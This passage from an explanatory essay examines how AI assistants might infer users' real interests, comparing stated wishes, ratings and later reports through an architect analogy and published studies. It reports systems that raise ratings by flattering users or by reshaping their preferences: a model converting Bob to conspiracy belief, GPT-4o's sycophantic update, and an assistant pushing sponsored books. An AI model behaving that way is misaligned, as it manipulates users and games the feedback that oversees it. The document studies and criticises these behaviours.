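Developers could instead ask users months later how satisfied they are. The answers would reflect experience that simulations lack, but there would be far fewer of them to learn from. A rater can compare several pairs of replies in an hour, while a family has to live in a house before it can say how it likes living there. Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant for advice about moving and 5% answer a survey two years later. The developer would have 500 answers about a model it had probably replaced by then. Each answer would also reflect the builder, the neighbours and the economy, so the developer would learn little about which sentence of the advice was bad. *Position* notes that longer-term outcomes are hard to turn into the frequent signals that training needs, while product incentives reward quick and pleasant conversations.

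Companies therefore look for early signs of later satisfaction. *GenRec* (2026), which describes a recommendation system at Netflix, calls long-term measures noisy and delayed. The system instead estimates from past data how strongly each kind of viewing correlates with long-term outcomes, and gives more weight to the best predictors. This is a sensible compromise, but the estimates are another proxy that training can exploit. People who finish a series may stay subscribed because they like the service, and getting more people to finish a series may not make them like the service more.

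Thumbs-up ratings are easier to collect, but *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models trained to predict them were unsuitable for direct training, partly because users often give them at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. People's actions may be more informative. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests learning from events such as returned goods, cancelled bookings and repeated requests, since a customer who is too polite to complain may still send the dishwasher back. But these signals arrive late, and it is not yet known whether an assistant could learn from them over long periods. They would also miss any dissatisfaction the family has with its house, which can't be returned.

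### Raising the score by changing the person

Even if reports of later satisfaction were plentiful and prompt, a system could earn higher ratings by changing what people want instead of giving them what they want. The landlord's assistant could get the tenant to rate her flat 8 by arranging for someone to fix the walls or, at less cost, by persuading her that every flat in the city is damp. If Gilbert and Ebert are right that people grow fonder of choices they can't undo, a system could also raise satisfaction by steering people towards contracts they can't cancel.

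Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem by letting the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total after n steps is

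−100 + 100(n − 1).

This is zero after two steps and positive from the third step on, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert Bob. All his later ratings are sincere, and a researcher who surveyed him at the end would find him satisfied.

Planning over a shorter period would protect Bob, because a system that planned only one or two steps ahead would gain nothing by converting him. But it would encourage clickbait, which gets clicks right away but erodes users' trust over time. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no choice of period removes every incentive to influence people.

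They then compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement a system should follow when the person changes.

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement of each moment at the time | It pays to make them easier to please |
| Their final judgement of everything that happened | Their earlier wishes count for nothing |
| Their judgement at the start | It can trap them in old wishes, or make them miserable fulfilling them |
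| The judgements they would have come to without the system | It gives up on helping them develop further |
| Their judgement of each moment, without changing them | Almost any useful action may be off limits |
| Their judgement of the next moment only | Clickbait pays |
| One judgement that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which one that is |
| Their judgement, but only through actions that every version of them prefers to having no system | There may be no such actions |

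Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF for chatbots to following a person's final judgement, because raters judge a conversation after it could already have influenced them. A satisfaction survey two years later would also be a final judgement, made after more time for influence. Relying on the original wish is no safer. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant faithful to that ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. An architect who held the family to its first brief, whatever the family learned along the way, would make a similar mistake.

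The most cautious rule, in the table's last row, would not help the mother who would come to prefer whichever home she lived in. She now rates staying in the flat above moving to the house, so an assistant following the rule could not help her move, although she would be glad of it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues also point out that Bob's case is mathematically indistinguishable from a benign one. The same numbers could describe a person who dislikes their first opera and comes to love the rest.

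*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern to whole populations. It warns that systems tied closely to people's past preferences become steadily less suited to a society as its norms change. *Constructive Alignment* proposes accepting some influence but limiting how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. It would measure how far those preferences are from a baseline, such as what they would be with minimal intervention, and set one limit for each step and another for the total over a given period.

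Such a budget could have prevented Bob's sudden conversion, but it limits the size of a change more directly than its quality. A father who learns from an assistant what gardening involves and drops the idea within a day might use up more of the budget than a tenant who slowly comes to accept the damp.

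## Evidence from people who use AI assistants

Bob is fictional, and researchers gave the television buyers a requirement to meet. People who use an assistant in daily life make their own requests. To find out whether those requests, and users' ratings of the replies, diverge from their welfare, researchers would have to record both and later ask each person how they are doing. Most studies instead compare the user's rating with a second opinion on whether the reply was good for the user, which may come from a company's staff, strangers on the internet or another AI model. A second opinion can be right, but it doesn't measure the user's welfare.

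### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. By that Sunday, staff had concluded that the new version was too sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

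The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To see how that can happen, suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while each new signal gives the honest reply 1 and the flattering one 3. If one new signal counts for 20% of the total, the honest reply still wins by 1.8 to 1.4, so a team that tested two such signals separately would approve both. Together, the two signals count for 40%, and the flattering reply wins by 1.8 to 1.6.

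Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version. In such tests, it looks at thumbs ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and how much they use the model. The users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later said that this had been the wrong decision.

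This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. It includes no comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much that data contributed to the mistake. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That is plausible, but OpenAI did not report asking the same users later whether the advice had served them well. The evidence against their ratings is only the opinion of OpenAI's staff.

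### Being told that you were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested what flattery does to people who ask for advice about a quarrel. They first measured how common flattery is, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post used, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 AI models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, so newer ones may do better or worse.

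In two experiments, 1,605 people then imagined being in such a dispute and read one reply. In a third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that endorsed what they had done or one that disapproved. These are the differences between the two groups in the third experiment, on scales from 1 to 7.

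| What participants rated | Flattering model minus critical model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

The replies affected people's view of the quarrel more when they only imagined it, perhaps because they had no memories of their own to set against what they read. In that case, those who read a flattering reply rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

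A half-point difference in rated quality shows only a modest preference. But a company that chose between the two models by their ratings would still choose the flattering one, because a test on thousands of users can detect much smaller differences.

It is less clear that the flattered participants were worse off. Forum users had at least judged the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real ones, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in the preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the critical model's replies led them towards an apology they did not owe. The experiments also had no neutral model, because people often read neutral replies as approval. So the half-point gap in willingness to make amends could exist because flattery lowered that willingness, criticism raised it, or both.

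Cheng and colleagues took all these measurements straight after the exchange, so they don't know whether anyone apologised, or was glad a month later to have done so. The results show that flattery raises immediate ratings and changes what people intend to do. The claim that this harms them depends on a further opinion about how people ought to behave after a quarrel. That opinion is reasonable, particularly because the quarrel involves someone else. An apology may matter most to that other person, who doesn't rate the assistant.

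### Advice that people follow

A trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, comes closer to measuring welfare. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned participants to one of eight groups that discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, or to a ninth that talked about hobbies and interests.

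Participants answered questionnaires on depression, anxiety, mood and general well-being before the chat, straight after it and two to three weeks later. About 95% took part in the follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues combined the answers into one well-being score and compared how it changed in the advice groups and the hobby group.

| When they answered | Advice groups' change minus hobby group's change | 95% interval |
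|---|---|---|
| Straight after the chat | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

The early difference is unsurprising, since talking about a problem for twenty minutes will cheer most people up less than talking about a hobby. The later result is more informative. By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, yet on average they were doing no better than people who had chatted about their hobbies. The advice did not appear to harm them either. In every group, about 6% to 8% of participants had worsened by a clinically meaningful amount on the depression or anxiety questionnaire.

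People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, by 0.11 points at the follow-up. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, where 59.5% said they had followed them and the difference was 0.17. Acting on any suggestion may do people good, or people who follow suggestions may have been about to feel better anyway. A developer that surveyed only its advice-seekers would have missed this comparison and might have reported the 0.11-point difference as proof that the advice worked.

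The same problem affects hindsight ratings. At the follow-up, the researchers asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, and the same was true of advice about hobbies. Without the hobby group, these ratings would have looked like evidence that discussing personal problems with a chatbot helps.

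The trial had no group that went without a chat, so both kinds of chat may have helped, or neither. Three weeks is too short to judge advice about changing careers, and a general well-being score could miss a narrow benefit, such as finally seeing a doctor about a rash. The researchers added a filter that blocked harmful advice, which would otherwise have reached about 1% of participants, so the trial provides little evidence about assistants without one.

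Giving GPT-4o information about participants made a small difference. With it, 77.7% followed the advice, compared with 73.6% without it, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 points higher. Even with this information, participants did no better than the hobby group.

People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. They may still have thought about the advice before following it, which would make this less worrying. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

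A single conversation is also very different from regular use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites another randomised trial, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, in which sustained use of AI brought no discernible long-term benefit to people's psychological or social health. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute described studies over time in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. This resembles the case of the patient with two toasters, whose choices did not reflect the shocks. A company that counted return visits could easily mistake this growing demand for growing satisfaction.

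### Messages that people wished they had not sent

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for rarer and more serious harm in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the company's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and summarised them. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might weaken someone's own judgement:

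- Claude confirms or encourages a false belief, such as that the neighbours are spying on the user.
- The user leaves moral judgements to Claude, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- The user leaves personal decisions to Claude, for example by having it write every message to someone they are dating.

Severe problems were rare. The most common kind, encouraging false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe problem of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

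Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of problem, conversations with a moderate or severe problem got a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern was the same across subjects, so people rating personal chats more generously than failed code can't fully explain it.

Ratings were also above average when the user had clearly adopted a false belief. They were well below average when the user had acted on Claude's words and the conversation suggested that doing so went against their values. In one group of about 50 such cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately, a typical comment being "it wasn't me".

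These ratings fit the idea that people rate an assistant lower only for harm they notice. Someone who regrets a message knows it went wrong, but someone who now believes in a conspiracy thinks Claude helped uncover it. Waiting longer before asking for a rating would reveal more of the first kind of harm than the second. However, part of the difference in ratings comes from how Sharma and colleagues identified the first kind of case. They used expressions of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

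Regret is a user's own hindsight judgement, so it is closer to a measure of welfare than anything in the flattery experiments, but the evidence of it is very incomplete. Among the 1.5 million conversations, 0.018%, or about 270, contained signs that someone had acted against their own values. Such signs could appear only if the user came back to the same conversation and mentioned what had happened. The figures would not include a person who sent a message, lost a friend and never told Claude, or one who was grateful for the wording and never returned to the conversation.

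The other classifications are second opinions from Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by the same company as the assistant it was judging. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale from none to severe, since it counts "mild" and "moderate" as close enough. The researchers also couldn't see how the same users would have rated a better reply. People who asked "what should I say?" may have given a thumbs-up simply because they got an answer.

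Raw ratings need not determine what an assistant learns. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations that invited bad answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. This selection barely changed the share of replies that weakened the user's judgement. The reward model therefore did better than the thumbs data would suggest, but it offered little protection. The result is consistent with OpenAI's account, in which problems began when user ratings diluted a more careful signal.

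### When people's stated wishes are the better guide

Developers have other quick signals besides ratings. OpenAI's tests also counted how much people used a model, and social media companies have long chosen what to show people by predicting what they will click on, reply to or linger over. A user's stated wishes may be better evidence than these signals, because people pay attention to many things they would rather not see. The father's glances at the building site opposite, for example, are not good evidence that he wants more cranes there.

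In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two signals on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

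| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with the most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see more tweets like these (all tweets) | +0.06 standard deviations |
| Users wanted to see more tweets like these (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Anger that users saw in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger that users felt | +0.27 |
| Users' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. But judged by what users said they wanted, the ranking was barely better than showing the latest tweets, and it was worse for politics.

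Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made from the ten tweets that each user had most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking. But the hostility fell mainly because the new feed left out attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People who choose their own feed may get a calmer one that rarely contradicts them. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them from Twitter's ranking, so a larger set might have included more tweets from civil opponents.

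Users gave these answers just after reading an example of what they were accepting or refusing, so the answers are not quite like the wishes a client states to an architect. They also aren't evidence of welfare. Milli and colleagues surveyed people about tweets at a single point in time, and they cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on political hostility over up to three months. More anger is a reason to suspect Twitter's ranking served people badly, but someone may reasonably choose to read news that makes them angry.

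Northwestern University (2026) describes a newer, longer experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. Over two months of weekly surveys, the feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform. Repeated surveys still measure satisfaction rather than welfare as a whole, but they can show whether people tire of a feed they liked in the first week.

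### What developers say they aim for

Leading developers now say that an assistant should sometimes avoid telling users what they want to hear. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, said that the assistant shouldn't agree to everything and may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the document has changed substantially since the first version in 2024, partly as the company learned more about its users.

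OpenAI therefore already had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o two months later. A Model Spec, like a building brief, does not guarantee a good result. After withdrawing the model, OpenAI promised to check for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when users' ratings looked good. Giving expert testers' judgement more weight relative to users' ratings is probably an improvement, although experts can be wrong too, as the Chilean officials were about water heaters.

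Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, describing the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. Amanda Askell, the constitution's first-named author, told Axios in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic". She also said that telling someone a hard truth can be a way to care about them, provided it isn't harsh.

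These aims leave much to judgement. Suppose a man asks for a message to send to his former wife that night. Refusing would treat him like a child, but supplying only the text may help him do something he will regret by morning. The assistant could write the message and ask whether it sounds like him. Sharma and colleagues similarly suggest that assistants check in with users occasionally, as people do in other relationships.

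None of these studies tested whether that kind of resistance leaves people better off. Cheng and colleagues came closest with their critical model, but they stopped measuring when the chat ended. Luettgau and colleagues followed up weeks later, but they varied how cautious, practical and well informed the assistant was, not how readily it disagreed. Researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that pushes back or one that doesn't, then ask them a month later about the quarrel, the message and the former wife.

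## How to infer what users want from both kinds of evidence

Until someone runs a trial like that, architects and developers have to rely on wishes and ratings, both of which can mislead. If they know roughly how far off each tends to be, and in which direction, they can correct both and combine the results.

### Combining a wish with a later report

Suppose an architect wants to estimate how good a large garden would be for the family, on a scale from 0 to 100. Experience with similar families suggests 50, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of such families fall between 40 and 60. The family has never had a garden and rates the idea 80. It then rents a house with a large garden for a year and rates the garden 60.

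Suppose the architect also knows that families who only imagine a garden overrate it by 15 points on average, and that their errors have a standard deviation of 10. Families who have lived with a garden still overrate it by 5 points on average, perhaps because they have grown attached to it, but their errors vary less, with a standard deviation of 5. Subtracting these biases lowers the wish to 65 and the report to 55.

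Each piece of evidence gets a weight proportional to 1 divided by its squared deviation, so halving the deviation quadruples the weight.

| Evidence | Raw value | Known bias | Corrected value | Deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar families | 50 | none | 50 | 10 | 1/6 |
| The family's wish | 80 | +15 | 65 | 10 | 1/6 |
| The family's later report | 60 | +5 | 55 | 5 | 4/6 |

The best estimate is (50 + 65 + 4 × 55) ÷ 6, or about 55.8. Its deviation is 1 ÷ √(1/100 + 1/100 + 1/25), or about 4.1, smaller than that of any single piece of evidence. These formulas are exact if the errors are independent and follow bell curves.

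Before the year of renting, the architect would have estimated 57.5, with a deviation of 7.1. So a badly exaggerated wish can still be good evidence, as long as the architect knows how exaggerated it is.

The calculation assumes that the wish is a forecast of enjoyment. If the family would still want the garden after learning how little they would enjoy it, part of the wish is a decision, and the architect should not subtract 15 points from that part.

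### Errors that more data cannot remove

Suppose the family answers the same question every week for two years while renting, giving about 100 answers that average 60. If the weekly errors are independent, the average has a deviation of only 0.5. The architect subtracts the usual 5 points and becomes almost certain that the value is 55. But if this family overrates its garden by 12 points, the true value is 48, and each further answer makes the architect more certain of the wrong number. If the architect allowed that the bias might be 5 points higher or lower than usual, the deviation of the estimate would never fall below 5, however often the family answered.

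Records of earlier clients aren't enough to determine the biases either. If wishes average 10 points higher than later reports, the biases could be 15 and 5, or many other pairs with the same difference.

| Bias in wishes | Bias in reports | Corrected wish | Corrected report | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 70 | 60 | 60.0 |
| 15 | 5 | 65 | 55 | 55.8 |
| 25 | 15 | 55 | 45 | 47.5 |

Odermatt and Stutzer's study of German home buyers has the same limit. It measured how far the buyers' predictions differed from their later reports, not how far either differed from their welfare.

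The errors may also be correlated. Gilbert and Ebert's students grew fonder of a print they couldn't exchange, and a family that asked for a garden and got one may talk itself into liking it. An architect who ignored the correlation would count the same enthusiasm twice. Suppose the error in the family's wish consists of the error in its report plus a separate error. If the deviations are 5 for the report and 10 for the wish, the correlation between the two errors is 0.5, and the correct weight for the wish is zero. The estimate falls to 54, with a deviation of 4.5.

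An AI assistant can create a shared error of this kind. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose a book to receive. Among people who used a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to an assistant instructed to promote them. Participants could then trade their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups.

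A researcher who compared what these readers chose with how much they valued it would not have detected the sales pitch. The readers may not have lost anything, since random sponsorship doesn't make a book worse and the assistant may have found sponsored books that suited them. But they decided whether to keep the book before reading it, so their decision can't show whether they lost anything. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and barely changed in the search group.

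### Telling a preference from a mistake

The architect's trouble with the two biases is one case of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two parts: the person's reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

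They proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because whatever a person wants, one can suppose a planner that ignores those wants and produces the observed behaviour. For example, all of these explanations fit everything the family has ever done.

| What the family wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what it does | Perfectly |
| The opposite of what it does | As badly as possible |
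| Nothing in particular | It would act this way whatever it wanted |
| Evenings together in a quiet house | Fairly well, but it underestimates the drive to work |

Most people would accept only the last explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the others. The first three need hardly any information beyond a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest possible. They argue, but don't prove, that the last explanation is more complicated because it also has to specify how strong each of the family's biases is. They do show that reversing both the wants and the planning in any explanation gives another that is about as simple, in which the family wants the opposite.

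Asking the family doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour. An investigator who hears "we're disappointed with the house" has to assume that people usually mean such statements and know whether they are true. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. So an architect can reasonably conclude that the family misjudged the drive, but that conclusion depends on a view about what counts as a mistake, which the architect can't get from watching the family, however long they watch.

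Knowing how someone reached a decision can help us infer what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in the game against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his are better. Her move is the same either way, but knowing whether she had been working out the odds or studying his face would help distinguish the two motives. Interviewers who use laddering look for the same kind of evidence when they ask a client why a garden matters.

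### Where outside information comes from

Researchers can also start from cases where they already know what people want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player serving in a game. If researchers assume the player wants to win, they can infer the player's beliefs from the player's choices. Housing researchers could apply a similar approach to damp. Almost nobody wants a damp house, so if 30% of buyers fail to notice damp during a viewing, buying a damp house is poor evidence that the buyer doesn't mind damp.

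Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. They train a model on examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind it, and the model learns to infer goals from new behaviour, even when that behaviour is clumsy. The method came close to the maximum score on an earlier test and worked on simulated robot tasks. However, the new behaviour has to come from the same kind of people in the same kind of situation as the training examples. Nobody has a collection of correct answers to train on for a question like how good a garden is for a family.

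Repeated choices can help if people learn from them. For example, a person's fiftieth choice of recipe is probably better evidence of their taste than their first choice of house. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) works out when an observer can infer the goals of someone who starts out choosing badly and improves. It proves that certain methods succeed for some kinds of learner, and that no such guarantee is possible for others.

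But some people's mistakes don't fade with practice. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a user who keeps choosing among the same options and misperceives how they turn out. Suppose someone's favourite kind of recipe succeeds 40% of the time, but they remember half of the failures as successes. To them it seems to succeed 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). If they misperceive the other options in the same way, they will choose exactly like an unbiased person whose recipes really do succeed that often. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two people made them.

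The observer can sometimes detect confirmation bias by interfering with the results a person gets. People with this bias discount bad results more heavily the surer they are of a favourite. Biechy and colleagues proved that if the observer deliberately makes the favourite fail enough times in a row, an unbiased person will give up on it, while a biased person will stick with it. The test can fail if the person misperceives results at a fixed rate regardless of what they believe. An assistant also shouldn't spoil someone's dinners to study them. It could instead show the person reviews that criticise the favourite and see whether they take any notice, but the proof doesn't cover that test.

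### Reading a brief in its context

People who write a specification typically have certain situations in mind and don't consider others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects the robot to meet only grass and dirt, so she never mentions lava. A robot that treats her instructions as a complete statement of what she wants may drive straight into lava.

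Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot treat the instructions as evidence. They assume that she chose instructions that would lead to good results in the places she had in mind. The robot then reasons in four steps:

1. It works out how it would behave if it followed the instructions in those places.
2. For each goal she might really have, it works out how good that behaviour would be.
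3. It raises the probability of goals that make the behaviour good and lowers the probability of the others.
4. In a new place, it chooses a route that turns out acceptably even under the worst goal that is still plausible.

The third step uses the formula

P(goal | instructions) ∝ P(goal) × e^(β × V) ÷ Z,

where V is the value of the behaviour under that goal, β measures how good the engineer is at writing instructions, and Z adjusts for how well other instructions would have served the same goal.

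The places she had in mind contained no lava, so the robot would behave the same way there whether she feared lava or liked it. It therefore learns a lot about how she feels about grass but nothing about lava, and because it is cautious, it avoids lava. In simulations where lava covered 5% of the map, robots that reasoned this way drove into it less often than robots that took the instructions literally. Both kinds did worse when they first had to classify the terrain. The literal robots sometimes mistook lava for the target, and the others had more trouble working out which goals were plausible.

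An architect can read a brief in the same way. Suppose the family asks for bedrooms on the north side while hoping to buy a plot with a main road to the south. That sale falls through, and the family instead buys a plot with a railway to the north. On the first plot, bedrooms on the north side would have been both quiet and cool, so the architect can't tell from the brief which of the two the family wanted. Following the brief literally would now put the children's bedrooms next to the railway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a comparable case, in which two sensors agreed in familiar places and disagreed in new ones. Their robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised, much as a careful architect would look for a room that is both cool and quiet.

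The brief also doesn't mention radon, but the family has never heard of it, so the architect shouldn't conclude that they don't mind breathing it.

This kind of caution also rules out good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything its designer failed to mention will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. An equally cautious architect would ignore a dry, sunny attic that could make a wonderful workshop. The method also assumes that the designer's errors are random, whereas clients tend to make the same errors, such as underestimating noise. The researchers expect follow-up questions to be the key to using the method well. These questions probably need to be concrete, because the true goal may be something the designer "knows implicitly", as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it. A client can more easily answer "Would you rather have warm bedrooms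 or quiet ones?" than "What did you mean by north?"

### Letting the assistant ask

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes about which articles they liked, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should allow. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements of new cases. Across the 388 participants, interviews led to better predictions than written descriptions in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on every task, though the difference was not always statistically reliable.

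For email addresses, the written descriptions seemed to make the predictions slightly worse than no information. This may have been chance, but some people had described rules they didn't follow. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted an address that ended in .edu.

Later work suggests that the hard part is choosing what to ask. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), models writing a personalised summary often had near-perfect success when users volunteered their preferences, but succeeded much less often when they had to discover them. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 29% of models' attempts to find out what a user wanted led to a worse reply than a generic one.

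Bose and colleagues get better results by learning beforehand which preferences tend to go together. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often want worked examples too, so one answer can predict several others. Their system asked up to five questions, chose each based on earlier answers, and guessed the user's other preferences. Its final replies matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a much larger model trained by trial and error to ask questions. The test used simulated users, who probably answer more consistently than real people.

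*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) found that data about other people can show which aspects of a reply users care about, but can't fully determine what a given user prefers on each one. Similarly, an architect knows to ask every family about noise but doesn't know before asking whether a particular family minds it.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in an assistant with how they rated 29,347 replies. People who said a quality mattered to them favoured models that other users saw as strong on it, but they did not favour replies that scored higher on text measures meant to capture it. Concrete complaints were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave less credit for length in their ratings. So it may be better to ask users whether a reply was too long than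 to ask how much they value concision.

People don't always welcome questions. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), 50 participants most often preferred a direct answer, but were more open to questions about creative work, advice and dilemmas. Good questions can still save time overall. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a model trained to work with users over several turns. In a study of 201 people, those who used it finished 10.4% faster than those who used the original model.

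Questions also affect how people judge the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before replying. Two of every three replies broke one of the user's stated requirements, for example by offering a lock in two weeks to someone who needed it within one.

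| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. This was partly justified, since the replies they received fitted preferences they had just expressed. But they also accepted more of the flawed replies, especially when the flaw was in something the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% for other flaws). In terms of the garden example, asking questions made the wish more accurate but added to the upward bias in the later report. A developer who judged the questions by users' satisfaction would count only the benefit, so Zheng and colleagues' results are a reason to check replies against the user's requirements separately.

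### Trying it out

After a trial, people can judge an arrangement from experience instead of predicting whether they would like it. *Does Working from Home Work?* describes an experiment at a Chinese company's call centre, where staff who had volunteered to work from home were randomly assigned to do so or to stay in the office for nine months. Those at home became more satisfied with their work and were half as likely to quit. But when the company then let everyone choose, only half of the volunteers decided to work at home.

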